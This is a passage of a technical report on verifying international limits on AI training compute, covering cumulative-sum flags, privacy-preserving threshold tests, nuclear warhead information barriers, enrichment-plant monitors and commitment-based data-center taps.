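### Adding up small violations

A daily test uses only that day's figures, so an operator can stay just below the threshold indefinitely without being flagged. A cumulative counter addresses this by adding up the daily figures. For example, it could send a flag when unexplained chip-hours reach 6.9 million, a tenth of what a 10^26 FLOP run needs. An undeclared job on 10,000 chips would reach that total in 29 days. But the data center in the first example, with 20,000 unexplained chip-hours a day, would also reach it after 345 days, even if those hours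 were unexplained only because of poor records.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by subtracting an allowance each day. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories. It is a sequential test, which means that it decides after each new reading whether to raise an alarm or keep watching. The evidence score that Kimpson and colleagues used for their rhythm detector is another. The CUSUM score on day t is

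S_t = the larger of 0 and S_(t−1) + x_t − L − k

Here x_t is the day's reading, L is the legal limit and k is the allowance. The device sends a flag when the score S_t reaches a set value h. With L at 50,000 and k at 1,000, daily readings of 53,000, 51,500 and 54,000 raise the score from zero to 2,000, then 2,500, then 5,500. At a compliant site the score keeps falling back to zero.

With h at about 20,500, CUSUM raises one false alarm a year across 500 sites, the same rate as the strict daily test. The table shows roughly how long each test takes on average to flag a violation.

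| Busy chips above the limit | Daily test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 years | 21 days |
| 4,000 | 4 months | 7 days |
| 6,000 | 12 days | 4–5 days |
| 10,000 | 1–2 days | 2–3 days |

CUSUM detects small violations much faster than the daily test, but the daily test is slightly faster for large ones. A device could run both and send "yes" if either test is triggered, which would at most double the false alarms.

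These figures hold only if the meter's errors vary independently from day to day. If a meter always read 2,000 chips too high, CUSUM would flag a compliant site running at the limit after about three weeks. If it always read 2,000 too low, the operator could use 2,000 extra chips almost indefinitely. The allowance leaves a smaller gap. An operator that stayed 500 chips above the limit could expect to go more than six years without being flagged, but in that time the extra chips would supply less than half the compute for a 10^26 run.

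### Dividing work among sites

An operator can also stay below the threshold by splitting the work among sites. Suppose the device at each of ten sites sends a flag if undeclared work occupies more than 10,000 chips, and the operator runs undeclared work on 8,000 chips at each. Those 80,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 36 days without triggering a flag.

To catch this, the agreement has to apply the test to the sites' combined figure. The sites could add their figures with the secure method described earlier, compare the total with the threshold within the same calculation, and release only the yes/no answer. As with any joint total, independent errors partly cancel, but the inspector cannot tell which site to visit. A combined flag also misses work done outside the group, for instance at a data center in a friendly country.

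### How much information is in a flag?

Information theory measures a message by how hard it is to predict. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a flag has a probability p of being "yes", it carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A daily flag with p = 0.1% carries 0.011 bits, or about 4 bits a year. A year of hourly totals contains 8,760 figures. Rounded to whole percentage points, each can carry up to 6.7 bits, which makes about 58,000 in total. Regular daily patterns make the totals easier to predict, but tens of thousands of bits would probably remain.

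The number of bits in a message does not measure how much it matters. If a flag changes to "yes" on the day a host state moves civilian chips to a secret military project, that answer carries about 10 bits but could be more useful to a rival than a year of hourly totals from an ordinary commercial site.

A rival that could change the threshold could also learn much more. It could ask whether a site's use is above 50%, then above 75% or 25% depending on the answer, and so on, and find the site's use to within one percentage point in seven answers. The agreement therefore has to fix the threshold, or at least require both sides to approve each change.

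At a site that has declared only inference, a long series of "no" answers suggests that no large training run is under way. The agreement exists to provide this assurance, so the host state cannot avoid giving it. But the threshold setting determines how much else a "no" reveals. If a site normally keeps 71,000 chips busy, a rival can infer from a "no" at a setting of 75,000 that demand has not surged. At 95,000, the rival learns very little, but the operator could add a job on more than 20,000 chips without triggering a flag.

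### Telling silence from failure

A device that sent a message only when it detected a violation would be silent at a compliant site, but also if it had broken down or someone had cut its cable. The inspector therefore needs a regular message confirming that the device still works. The device signs each message cryptographically to prove where it came from, and includes the time or a serial number so that the operator cannot reuse an old one.

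Goldston and colleagues suggest that each instrument at an enrichment plant might need to send only two bits, perhaps every six hours. One bit would indicate whether the instrument was working, and the other would indicate either "nominal operation" or "human verification required". They think this might satisfy operators who want to protect commercial secrets and sensitive technology, though they say it needs much more analysis.

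One message every six hours would be enough to track computing, because 100,000 chips do less than 1% of the work of a 10^26-operation run in that time. The messages should always have the same length and go out at fixed times, because a change in either could carry extra information. A dishonest device could also hide data in the signature, which is several hundred bits long. Some signature schemes prevent this by allowing only one valid signature for each message.

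Maintenance is harder to handle. Goldston and colleagues warn that an operator could get around most of their instruments by claiming that part of the plant was offline for repairs. If such claims were frequent, inspectors would struggle to check them all. A compute agreement could limit each site's total outage. A limit of three days a year at a site with 100,000 chips would leave room for about a tenth of a 10^26 run.

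### Hiding small customers with noise

A flag can still expose an individual customer if that customer's job is what pushes the site past the setting. An algorithm called AboveThreshold prevents this using differential privacy, the guarantee described earlier for noisy totals. Wang, in *Lecture 4 SVT, Linear Query Release (Part II) and Private Selection*, reprints the standard version. For a data center it would work as follows, where Δ is again the most that a protected job can change any reading and a smaller ε means stronger protection:

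1. The device adds random noise to the alarm setting once, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 2Δ/ε.
2. Each day, it adds fresh noise with scale 4Δ/ε to the reading.
3. If the noisy reading is below the noisy setting, it answers "no" and continues the next day with the same noisy setting.
4. The first time the noisy reading reaches the noisy setting, it answers "yes" and stops.

The guarantee holds for any number of "no" answers. Suppose a protected job adds at most 500 chips to each reading, which makes a long series of "no" answers less likely. Raising the setting by 500 would offset the job's effect on every day. The noise on the setting makes such a shift almost as likely as no shift. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), whether the series lasts ten days or ten thousand. The final "yes" accounts for the other half of ε.

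With ε = 1 and Δ = 500 chips, the noise has a scale of 1,000 chips for the threshold and 2,000 for each reading. If the operator instead published a total every day for a year, with fresh noise added to each, protecting a customer who stayed all year equally well would need noise with a scale of 182,500 chips, which is more chips than the site has.

The margin of error grows slowly with the number of tests. A theorem in *Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) guarantees that, with probability 1 − β, all k answers are correct to within Δ × (8/ε) × ln(2k/β). For a year of daily tests and β = 5%, the margin is about 38,000 chips. Testing hourly multiplies the number of tests by 24 but raises the margin only to 51,000.

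This guarantee is pessimistic. A direct calculation from the noise shows that a setting 17,000 chips above normal use keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% for the whole year. At the site that normally keeps 71,000 chips busy, the setting could be 88,000. The 22,000-chip job from the earlier example, which raises use to 93,000, would then have about a 95% chance of causing a flag on its first day. A customer with 500 chips would remain well hidden.

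Alarms use up the protection. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) gives an improved version that can continue after an alarm, but the noise on each reading grows in proportion to the number of alarms allowed. Allowing ten alarms would raise the scale of the noise from 2,000 chips to 20,000. A host state that wants strong protection therefore also has a reason to want few false alarms.

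Lyu and colleagues examined six published versions of the method, including their own, and found that four did not provide the claimed privacy. Some added too little noise or none to the readings, and two never limited the number of alarms. Another released the noisy reading along with each "yes". An inspector might well ask for that reading, but reusing the same noise to provide it would break the guarantee. Even the paper that first exposed several of these errors contained a faulty proof. Both sides would need to check the exact algorithm in the device, since a small change can remove the privacy protection.

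### Revealing nothing below a set count

Cryptography can also keep individual warnings unreadable until there are enough of them. The basic tool is secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them can recover it but any fewer reveal nothing. Similarly, two points determine a straight line, but a single point could lie on infinitely many lines. More complicated curves can require 30 points.

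In August 2021 Apple announced that it planned to use this approach on a very large scale, to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos users upload to iCloud. In a review of the system's security, Apple (2021) explains that each phone would compare a digital fingerprint of every uploaded photo with an encrypted list. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher containing the result, which the phone could not read. Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account passed a set number of matches, initially 30. Phones would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches below 30.

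Apple tested the fingerprints on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of five million photos would contain five false matches on average. If false matches are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 3 in 100 trillion.

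The same principle could reduce false alarms from data centers. With a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, an honest site has about three false warnings a day. If the inspector could read nothing until a site had 15 warnings in one day, 500 sites would produce less than one false alarm a decade, instead of 1,440 a day without the threshold. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested hid 73% of training windows, which would still leave about 78 warnings a day on average. But false warnings may not be independent, because an innocent job with a rhythm like that of training could trigger one in almost every window.

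Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure covered only accidental matches. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by security researchers including Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, points out that tools for making harmless images match had already been published. Apple had planned a second, secret comparison and human review to catch such images.

More broadly, the group objected that the system could easily serve other purposes. Governments could press Apple to lower the threshold from 30 or to search for other pictures, such as photos of protest leaders. Apple said it would include an image only if child-safety organizations in two separate jurisdictions had listed it, but two governments could cooperate. The list also had to stay secret, so outsiders could not fully check what was on it. Apple responded that every user would receive the same list and threshold in a signed operating system, and that users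 could look up the threshold on their phones.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also warned of "broader abuses", according to Fortune (2021). Apple delayed the launch in September 2021 and canceled the plan in December 2022, Gizmodo reported. In a letter to a child-safety group, Apple (2023) said that scanning would endanger users' security and privacy. It now shared the critics' concern and asked how users could know that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity.

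A host state is in a stronger position than an iPhone user because it controls the building and can insist on examining the device's software and approving every update. An inspector may want to keep the detection method secret so that an operator cannot practice evading it, much as Apple had to keep its list secret. But then the host state could not be sure what the device was detecting. For both sides to accept the device, the method probably has to work even when the operator knows all its details.

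### How sensitive must a flag be?

A flag that misses some violations can still deter them. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell study participants in a cryptographic calculation who will cheat if they expect to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell argue that many people in business, politics and diplomacy behave this way. Their definition of security requires a minimum probability of catching any attempt to cheat, and designers can adjust that minimum to the situation.

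The calculation requires far fewer resources if the participants accept some chance that cheating goes undetected. In one method, a participant prepares two encrypted copies of a calculation, and the other participant picks one at random to open and check. This catches a cheater half the time, and using ten copies raises the chance to 90%.

In this model, cheating does not pay if

p × C > G

where p is the probability of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the gain from cheating. The required detection probability is therefore more than G/C. If the gain is half the cost, p must be above 50%. If the gain is as large as the cost, even certain detection is not enough.

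This version assumes that the cheater keeps the gain after being caught. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on false reporting in supply chains, also gives the condition for a cheater who gains nothing if caught. The required probability is then more than G/(G + C), which is 33% if the gain is half the cost, 50% if they are equal and 80% if the gain is four times the cost.

For AI training, the timing of the flag determines which condition applies. Other states may be able to stop a forbidden run if the flag comes halfway through, but after the run the cheater already has a finished model. If an inspector needs an 80% chance of detection within the first 15 days of a 29-day run, and each day's test is independent, the daily flag needs only about a 10% chance of catching the violation each day. The strict daily test described earlier has that 10% chance when a site is about 6,300 chips above the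 limit. CUSUM would reach it for a considerably smaller violation.

When the days are not independent, waiting raises the chance of detection by less, as with the rhythm detector against the most effective disguise. The detector's 87% detection rate would deter a cheater who gains nothing if caught, as long as the gain from an undetected run was less than 6.7 times the loss from being caught. If the cheater would keep the model even if caught, the gain would have to be less than 0.87 times that loss.

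Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If other states dismiss half of all true flags as equipment faults, a 90% detection probability deters only as much as 45% would. Frequent false alarms make such dismissals more likely. Punishing every flag would weaken deterrence in a different way, because honest operators would sometimes pay the penalty too. If f is an honest operator's chance of a false alarm over the same period, and a cheater keeps its gain, the condition becomes

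(p − f) × C > G

If p is 90% and there are no false alarms, the penalty must be at least 1.1 times the gain. If p stays at 90% but the false-alarm rate f is 20%, the penalty must be at least 1.4 times the gain.

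## How did nuclear inspectors design instruments that answer only yes or no?

A threshold flag is useful only if the host state is sure that the device reveals nothing else and the inspector is sure that the flag is correct. Nuclear weapons experts have worked on the same problem since the 1990s, when they wanted an instrument that could examine a warhead and show only a green or red light.

### Recognizing a warhead without seeing its design

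Treaties between the United States and Russia limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easier to check than the warheads they carry. New START, which expired in February 2026, did not count warheads in storage. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need proof that each object handed over was a real warhead, since a state could submit a fake and keep the weapon.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) describes two kinds of fake warhead. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but the wrong material, such as plutonium from a power reactor. A geometric hoax has the right material in a useless shape, such as rough slabs instead of precisely made hollow spheres.

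Close measurement would expose either hoax, but it would also show the inspector how the weapon works. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build weapons, even indirectly, so they have to keep weapon designs from international inspectors.

An attribute check tests an object for a few agreed properties. The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1996 to 2002, chose three. The object had to contain plutonium. The plutonium had to be weapons-grade, meaning it had less than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239. The mass of the plutonium had to exceed a threshold set for each site.

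Attribute checks are fairly easy to cheat because the host knows the thresholds. If the minimum were 2 kilograms of plutonium and each weapon contained 4, the host could keep half the plutonium from every weapon and still pass. Vavrek and colleagues add that the properties may be secret, because they have to describe real warheads.

A template check compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might get one by visiting a missile base unannounced and picking a warhead at random. A template check can catch subtler hoaxes, but it requires much more detailed measurements, and both sides must guard the reference warhead all the way from the base.

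### Inside an information barrier

The Trilateral Initiative designed an instrument called the AVNG to carry out its three attribute checks. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how it works:

1. **Detectors.** The host places the object in a shielded box. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies identify plutonium and its isotopes. Another counts neutrons, which are needed along with the gamma rays to work out the mass.
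2. **Sealed processor.** Simple computers in a shielded cabinet analyze the readings. They have no hard drives. The software sits on memory chips that nobody can rewrite, and the readings stay in memory that goes blank when the power goes off.
3. **Agreed test.** The software compares each result with its threshold.
4. **Lights.** A one-way connection carries only the answers out of the cabinet. Each property gets a green light for yes or a red light for no.
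5. **Watchdog.** If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power and erases the readings.

The instrument has an open mode, in which inspectors can see all the data from unclassified test material, and a secure mode for real weapon parts. The measuring equipment receives no signal showing which mode is on. This makes it harder to rig the software to give correct results during tests and false ones afterwards, although a rigged program might still detect a weapon part from its radiation.

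### Why each side doubts the other's device

The host needs to certify that the instrument leaks no secrets, and the inspector needs to authenticate it, which means making sure that it works as designed and that its answers come from genuine measurements. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), note that even a jointly developed instrument needs authentication, because it will probably stay with the host between inspections.

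Each side has reason to distrust an instrument supplied by the other. If the inspector supplies it, the host may suspect a hidden recorder and will want to examine it in private. The inspector then can't be sure that the host left it unaltered. According to Mayhew, the United States or Russia might have rejected an IAEA instrument without giving a reason or returning it. If the host supplies the instrument, the inspector may suspect a hidden switch that turns the light green.

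Under the Trilateral Initiative, all three parties were to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could do so. Thomas Shea, who had headed its office at the IAEA, later described authentication as one of the unresolved issues, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*.

Random selection also helps. The inspector supplies n copies of the instrument, and the host takes apart all but two. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, give the chance that tampering escapes notice as

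p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

If the inspector rigged two of the ten copies, the chance that those would be the two that survive is about 2%. But a single rigged copy would survive 20% of the time, and one leaking instrument could be enough to reveal the secret.

### What the first prototypes showed

US experts demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. The following summer, outside the Trilateral Initiative, they showed a second prototype that checked six properties. Both had occasional faults that appeared only in secure mode, and engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode blocked the diagnostic messages. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes to the host alone, through a one-way connection, so that the inspector could be sure the host was not tampering.

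The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without inspecting any weapons material, but American and Russian laboratories kept working on the AVNG. They demonstrated a prototype in 2009 and tested it into 2010, which satisfied Russian security officials. The IAEA would still have had to authenticate the instrument before using it.

Britain and Norway tried building an instrument jointly from the start. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners had to work without discussing weapon secrets. Their information barrier checks one attribute, whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. It runs on batteries and uses standard electronic parts. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that two prototypes had their first field test in June 2009, during an exercise at a mock dismantling plant in Norway.

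*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, describes later tests on real plutonium. In 2012 the partners measured samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, then changed the analysis to make it more accurate. In 2014 they tested the new version on internationally recognized standard samples. By 2015 the barrier could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the partners were still working out how to interpret its answers for an unknown object in a working facility.

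In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegian inspectors never settled on an inspection plan because they could not judge whether the host could fake a measurement. The British staff playing the host would not describe how the warhead containers were built, and the inspectors knew too little about the building where the detector would stand. Even a perfect information barrier would not have given them this information.

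### Checking a warhead without recording its secrets

An instrument with an information barrier still records secret data, which must then be protected. Glaser and colleagues wanted a check that never recorded the secret data, so they borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else.

An example with marbles illustrates the method. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If all nine pairs match, the last pair probably does too, since he would miss a single mismatched pair only one time in ten. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining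 buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number. Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, applies this to warheads. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and produces bubbles in detectors behind it. The number of bubbles at each position would normally reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads every detector with enough bubbles to bring its expected total to an agreed figure.

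Suppose the figure is 1,000, and the reference warhead would add 600 bubbles at one position. The host preloads that detector with 400. An identical warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector sees a blank image. A hoax that adds 700 bubbles brings the total to 1,100, well outside the normal random variation of about 32. That variation is the same for any warhead design, so the inspector learns nothing from it either.

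A host could try preloading the detectors to match a hoax. The inspector therefore chooses at random which set of detectors to use with the reference warhead and which with the test object. If the host has preloaded one set for the hoax and the other for the real warhead, the inspector has a 50% chance each round of swapping them and exposing the fraud. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

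The 2014 results were computer calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with seven bubble detectors and patterns of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes. The team tested one pattern identical to the reference and four altered ones. The method could confirm a matching object and detect significant differences, but the experiment used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy.

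If the object does not match, some of its features appear in the image. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent to cheating, but an honest host that preloaded the detectors incorrectly could also reveal secrets. Vavrek and colleagues point out that the original method's fast neutrons cannot distinguish isotopes, so a host might pass the test with well-chosen substitute materials. Researchers have proposed using several neutron energies to address this.

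### A barrier made of 500 simple parts

Slower neutrons are better for identifying isotopes because each isotope strongly absorbs them at particular energies, called resonances. Faster neutrons reach a detector sooner, so the neutrons' arrival times show which energies are missing.

Engel and Danagoulian (2019) used this effect for a template check in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam, in front of both the reference and the test object. The inspector can compare the two results but cannot separate the object's effect from the filter's. In tests with molybdenum and tungsten, a box-shaped hoax looked identical to the genuine cylinder from the front, but turning both objects by 45 or 90 degrees exposed it.

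That experiment used a digital recorder, which captured the full range of neutron energies. The host would have to be sure that the recorder leaked none of this data, and the inspector would have to be sure that it had no hidden functions. Modern chips contain millions of components about 50 nanometers across, too small to check with X-ray images. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, but these still contain software that both sides would need to check.

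Kowitt and colleagues removed all digital equipment from the measurement. Their barrier consists of about 500 simple electronic components, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each around a centimeter in size. Inspectors could X-ray them, cut them open or test them individually on a bench. Many are common types, so they are easier to compare with parts bought elsewhere.

After each burst of neutrons, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage acts as a clock. One circuit opens a gate for the detector's signals when the voltage reaches an agreed level, and another closes it at a second level. While the gate is closed, an amplifier diverts the signals to ground, which erases them. Signals that pass through the gate reach a filter, which keeps only those with a strength typical of neutrons. A counter then shows the number of neutrons on a row of 16 lights, and the operator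 times the measurement with a stopwatch.

Raw signals from outside the agreed window reach only the 15 components of the gated amplifier, so the host can concentrate its search for leaks there.

The researchers used two time windows. Neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds include those that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. Neutrons that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds have energies at which neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a resonance. Dividing the first count rate by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam increases. Without the second window, the host could imitate uranium-235 with any material that blocks neutrons in general.

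At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, the team placed a thin foil of 91.7% enriched uranium in the beam to represent a genuine warhead part. A plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, served as the hoax, and a sheet of 19.8% enriched uranium as the secret filter. The table shows all seven results before any correction.

| Day | Uranium sample | Ratio |
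|---|---|---|
| September 2 | Enriched | 0.372 ± 0.024 |
| September 2 | Enriched | 0.366 ± 0.017 |
| September 3 | Enriched | 0.388 ± 0.014 |
| September 3 | Enriched | 0.390 ± 0.013 |
| September 3 | Depleted | 0.453 ± 0.019 |
| September 4 | Enriched | 0.374 ± 0.010 |
| September 4 | Depleted | 0.482 ± 0.016 |

On September 2 and 4, the enriched samples gave a combined ratio of 0.372, against 0.482 for the depleted one. The gap is about six times the measurement error, and one that large would occur by chance about once in a billion tries. On September 4, measuring the enriched sample took about two hours, and measuring the depleted one took about 75 minutes.

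Kowitt and colleagues left September 3 out of this result because their neutron source was unstable that day. The gap was only about three times the error, so the one-in-a-billion figure describes the instrument when its neutron source is working well. They could correct for the instability only with a digital recorder that counted all the neutrons, which they plan to replace with a simple analog counter.

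Unlike the AVNG, this barrier shows the inspector actual counts, and the two sides apply an agreed statistical test to the ratio. The circuit limits what the inspector can measure, but the secret filter has to hide what the counts would otherwise reveal about the warhead.

The windows also have to stay fixed. In another test, the researchers moved a narrow window step by step across a tungsten resonance and reproduced its shape. They suggest this as a more thorough way to check for hoaxes. But an inspector free to choose the windows could rebuild much of the data the barrier should block. Similarly, a rival who could move a threshold could work out a data center's use.

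The study has other limits, most of which its authors state:

- The samples were simple flat pieces of uranium at opposite extremes of enrichment. The team tested no plutonium and no realistic warhead shapes, and did not rotate the objects to expose geometric hoaxes.
- Someone could still insert a rigged component at the factory or during shipping. The study sets out no certification procedure.
- The 500 components do not include the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron source, all of which would need checking too.
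- Nobody has measured how far the settings drift over long periods, or how often they would need recalibration.
- Changing the measurement means physically altering the circuit, whereas a digital instrument needs only new settings.

### Monitors that run continuously

Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. The warhead instruments described here are therefore still demonstrations. The instruments also examine one object at a time, with people present, while a live compute report would have to run unattended for years. Uranium enrichment plants offer a closer precedent.

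These plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise its share of uranium-235. Power reactors typically need up to about 5%, and weapons need around 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Goldston and colleagues estimate that a large commercial plant could reconfigure an eighth of its centrifuges and make enough weapons-grade uranium for about 12 bombs a month.

The Continuous Enrichment Monitor, or CEMO, was designed to confirm that a plant was making only low-enriched uranium. Baker, Dekker and colleagues (1994), in *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants*, describe it from the viewpoint of Urenco, the company that ran the plants. A detector on the outside of a pipe measures gamma rays to find the amount of uranium-235 inside. It also measures how much the gas weakens a beam of X-rays, which gives the pressure. The monitor then calculates

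enrichment = K × (amount of uranium-235) ÷ (gas pressure)

where K is a constant set by calibration. To be cautious, it adds three times the statistical error before checking whether the result is still in the low-enriched range.

The CEMO was not a full information barrier. Inspectors wanted a yes/no answer, but its control unit, in a cabinet they could seal, also displayed and stored the enrichment and pressure. Those readings showed when a group of centrifuges stopped and for how long, much as an hourly facility total would show when a data center's chips were idle.

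From July 1992, a development model monitored eight groups of centrifuges at Urenco's plant in Capenhurst, England. Urenco reported that the model consistently confirmed low enrichment during normal operation and detected every interruption in the gas supply. The company cared about reliability because a false alarm would take a lot of work to resolve and cast unfair doubt on the plant. In one group, the signal from uranium deposits on the pipe wall was more than twice as strong as the signal from the gas, so the monitor needed recalibration. A similar monitor also performed well in a trial of only a few days at Urenco's plant in Almelo, in the Netherlands.

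These trials were good evidence of a low false-alarm rate, though Urenco gave no exact figure. They could not show how well the CEMO would detect weapons-grade uranium, because the plants made none. Inspectors were already checking both plants under international agreements, but the CEMO was still on trial. It apparently went into regular use later, since *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* (2012) calls it the "existing CEMO". The new monitor in that trial was usually accurate to within 1% of the measured enrichment, but some readings jumped by about 2%, and analyzing its data was slow and expensive.

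The IAEA installed its next monitor, the On-Line Enrichment Monitor, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2016 to check Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. The monitor measures gamma rays, temperature and pressure, with the pressure sensors inside a tamper-evident IAEA enclosure. Goldston and colleagues put the accuracy of its uranium-235 measurement at a few percent.

Pipe deposits are still a problem for this monitor because they give off the same gamma rays as the gas. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), experts must estimate and subtract the deposits' contribution, which takes time and makes the result less certain. The laboratory has built a prototype with two sets of detectors that view the pipe differently, so it can distinguish the gas from the deposits immediately. In January 2026 the prototype was being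 tested in Britain.

### The arrangement at Georges Besse II

At Georges Besse II, a very large enrichment plant in southern France, inspectors instead receive regular data from the operator's own equipment. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues explain in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* that scales under the uranium cylinders supply new weights every ten minutes. The parties limited the frequency because faster readings could reveal commercial secrets and details of the centrifuges. The data pass through a one-way connection to servers that the inspectors control, so malicious software cannot travel back into the plant.

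Software then checks that the uranium entering the plant equals the uranium leaving it. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of uranium containing 0.711% uranium-235 enter the centrifuges, and 900 kilograms of waste containing 0.25% come out. The remaining 100 kilograms must contain 4.86 kilograms of uranium-235, so their enrichment is 4.86%. If the operator secretly connected another cylinder, the uranium flowing into or out of it would make the totals unequal.

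The IAEA has used this system since November 2020 under its safeguards agreement with France and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. They began developing it in 2008. It replaced scheduled monthly visits and cut the person-days the IAEA spends on inspection by 60%. The operator no longer has to keep cylinders on site until an inspector can check them. Euratom's workload did not fall, because its inspectors maintain the computer system and carry out physical checks.

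The IAEA also kept its unannounced visits, partly to check that the data are genuine. Goldston and colleagues had warned in 2016 that scales shared with the operator are not a fully independent source of data. They proposed adding sealed instruments that measure gas flow through the pipes, so inspectors would not have to rely on the operator's scales alone.

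## Could an information barrier work inside a data center?

An information barrier in a data center would serve the same purpose as the warhead instruments, but its task would be much harder. A warhead is a fixed object, and inspectors ask one question about it. A large data center runs millions of different jobs a day, operators keep changing the software, and the parties may revise the rules. A circuit of 500 simple parts can count neutrons but can't rerun a language model, so a barrier for computing needs fast, programmable chips, which are much harder for two rivals to trust.

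In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers AI agreements significantly harder to verify than nuclear ones. A dangerous model doesn't necessarily require rare, detectable materials, and anyone who has it can easily copy it or send it abroad.

One advantage of digital records is that an operator can store an exact copy of what its chips received and sent, and an inspector can have it checked years later with new software. A cheater would have to guess in advance what that software will look for.

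### From the cable to the answer

Cankaya's 2026 design, the alternative to totals mentioned earlier, separates recording from checking:

1. The operator isolates a group of AI chips so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables.
2. A tap on each cable copies the traffic and computes a commitment for each batch. The tap doesn't interpret the contents, so its circuits can be simple and impossible to reprogram.
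3. Only the commitments leave the site. The inspector stores them and notes when they arrived.
4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list showing which commitments belong to which job.
5. At any later time, the inspector picks some of the commitments at random.
6. The operator feeds the matching records into a sealed group of computers on site. These confirm that the records match the commitments, rerun the job and check it against the rules.
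7. If everything is in order, the computers release only the commitments they checked. Otherwise they point to the commitments for the suspicious data.

Suppose an operator declares that it runs only an approved model, but secretly answers a tenth of its requests with an unapproved one. Months later, the inspector happens to pick a commitment that covers one of the unapproved model's answers. The operator can't change that answer, because an altered answer wouldn't match the commitment. The sealed computers rerun the recorded request on the approved model, get a different answer and report a problem.

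This works only if an honest rerun gives exactly the original answer. AI chips round their results as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change a word in the answer. Cankaya would have the operator record everything that affects the order, including the chip type, the exact model weights, how the work was split among chips, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during inference.

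Training is harder to record than inference. For inference, an isolated group can be as small as a few hundred chips, and the traffic that matters most is text. A training run links thousands of chips that constantly exchange large tables of numbers. The operator would have to put the whole cluster behind the taps, or the inspector would have to tap the internal cables. These cables carry so much data that Cankaya expects taps to be practical only if they record random samples.

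The design hides far more than per-chip counters do, but if each commitment covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number sent per hour shows how busy the site is, much like an hourly total. The operator could prevent this by adding dummy traffic to keep the rate constant. Cankaya also lets the operator label commitments, for example as an answer to a user or a file download. Labels help the inspector choose what to check, but they also reveal the site's mix of work.

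### Checking devices without trusting them

The host state has to be sure that the inspector's taps send out only commitments. An optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibers fused together, gives the operator a copy of every signal a tap sends. The operator computes the same commitments from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the tap's output, so any extra data shows up as a difference.

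A rigged tap could still hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light signals. To prevent this, the operator passes the signals through its own converter, which turns the light into electricity and back, and sends the signals on at times the tap can't control. The inspector may suspect that the converter alters the commitments, so another splitter returns a copy of the converter's output to the inspector's device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

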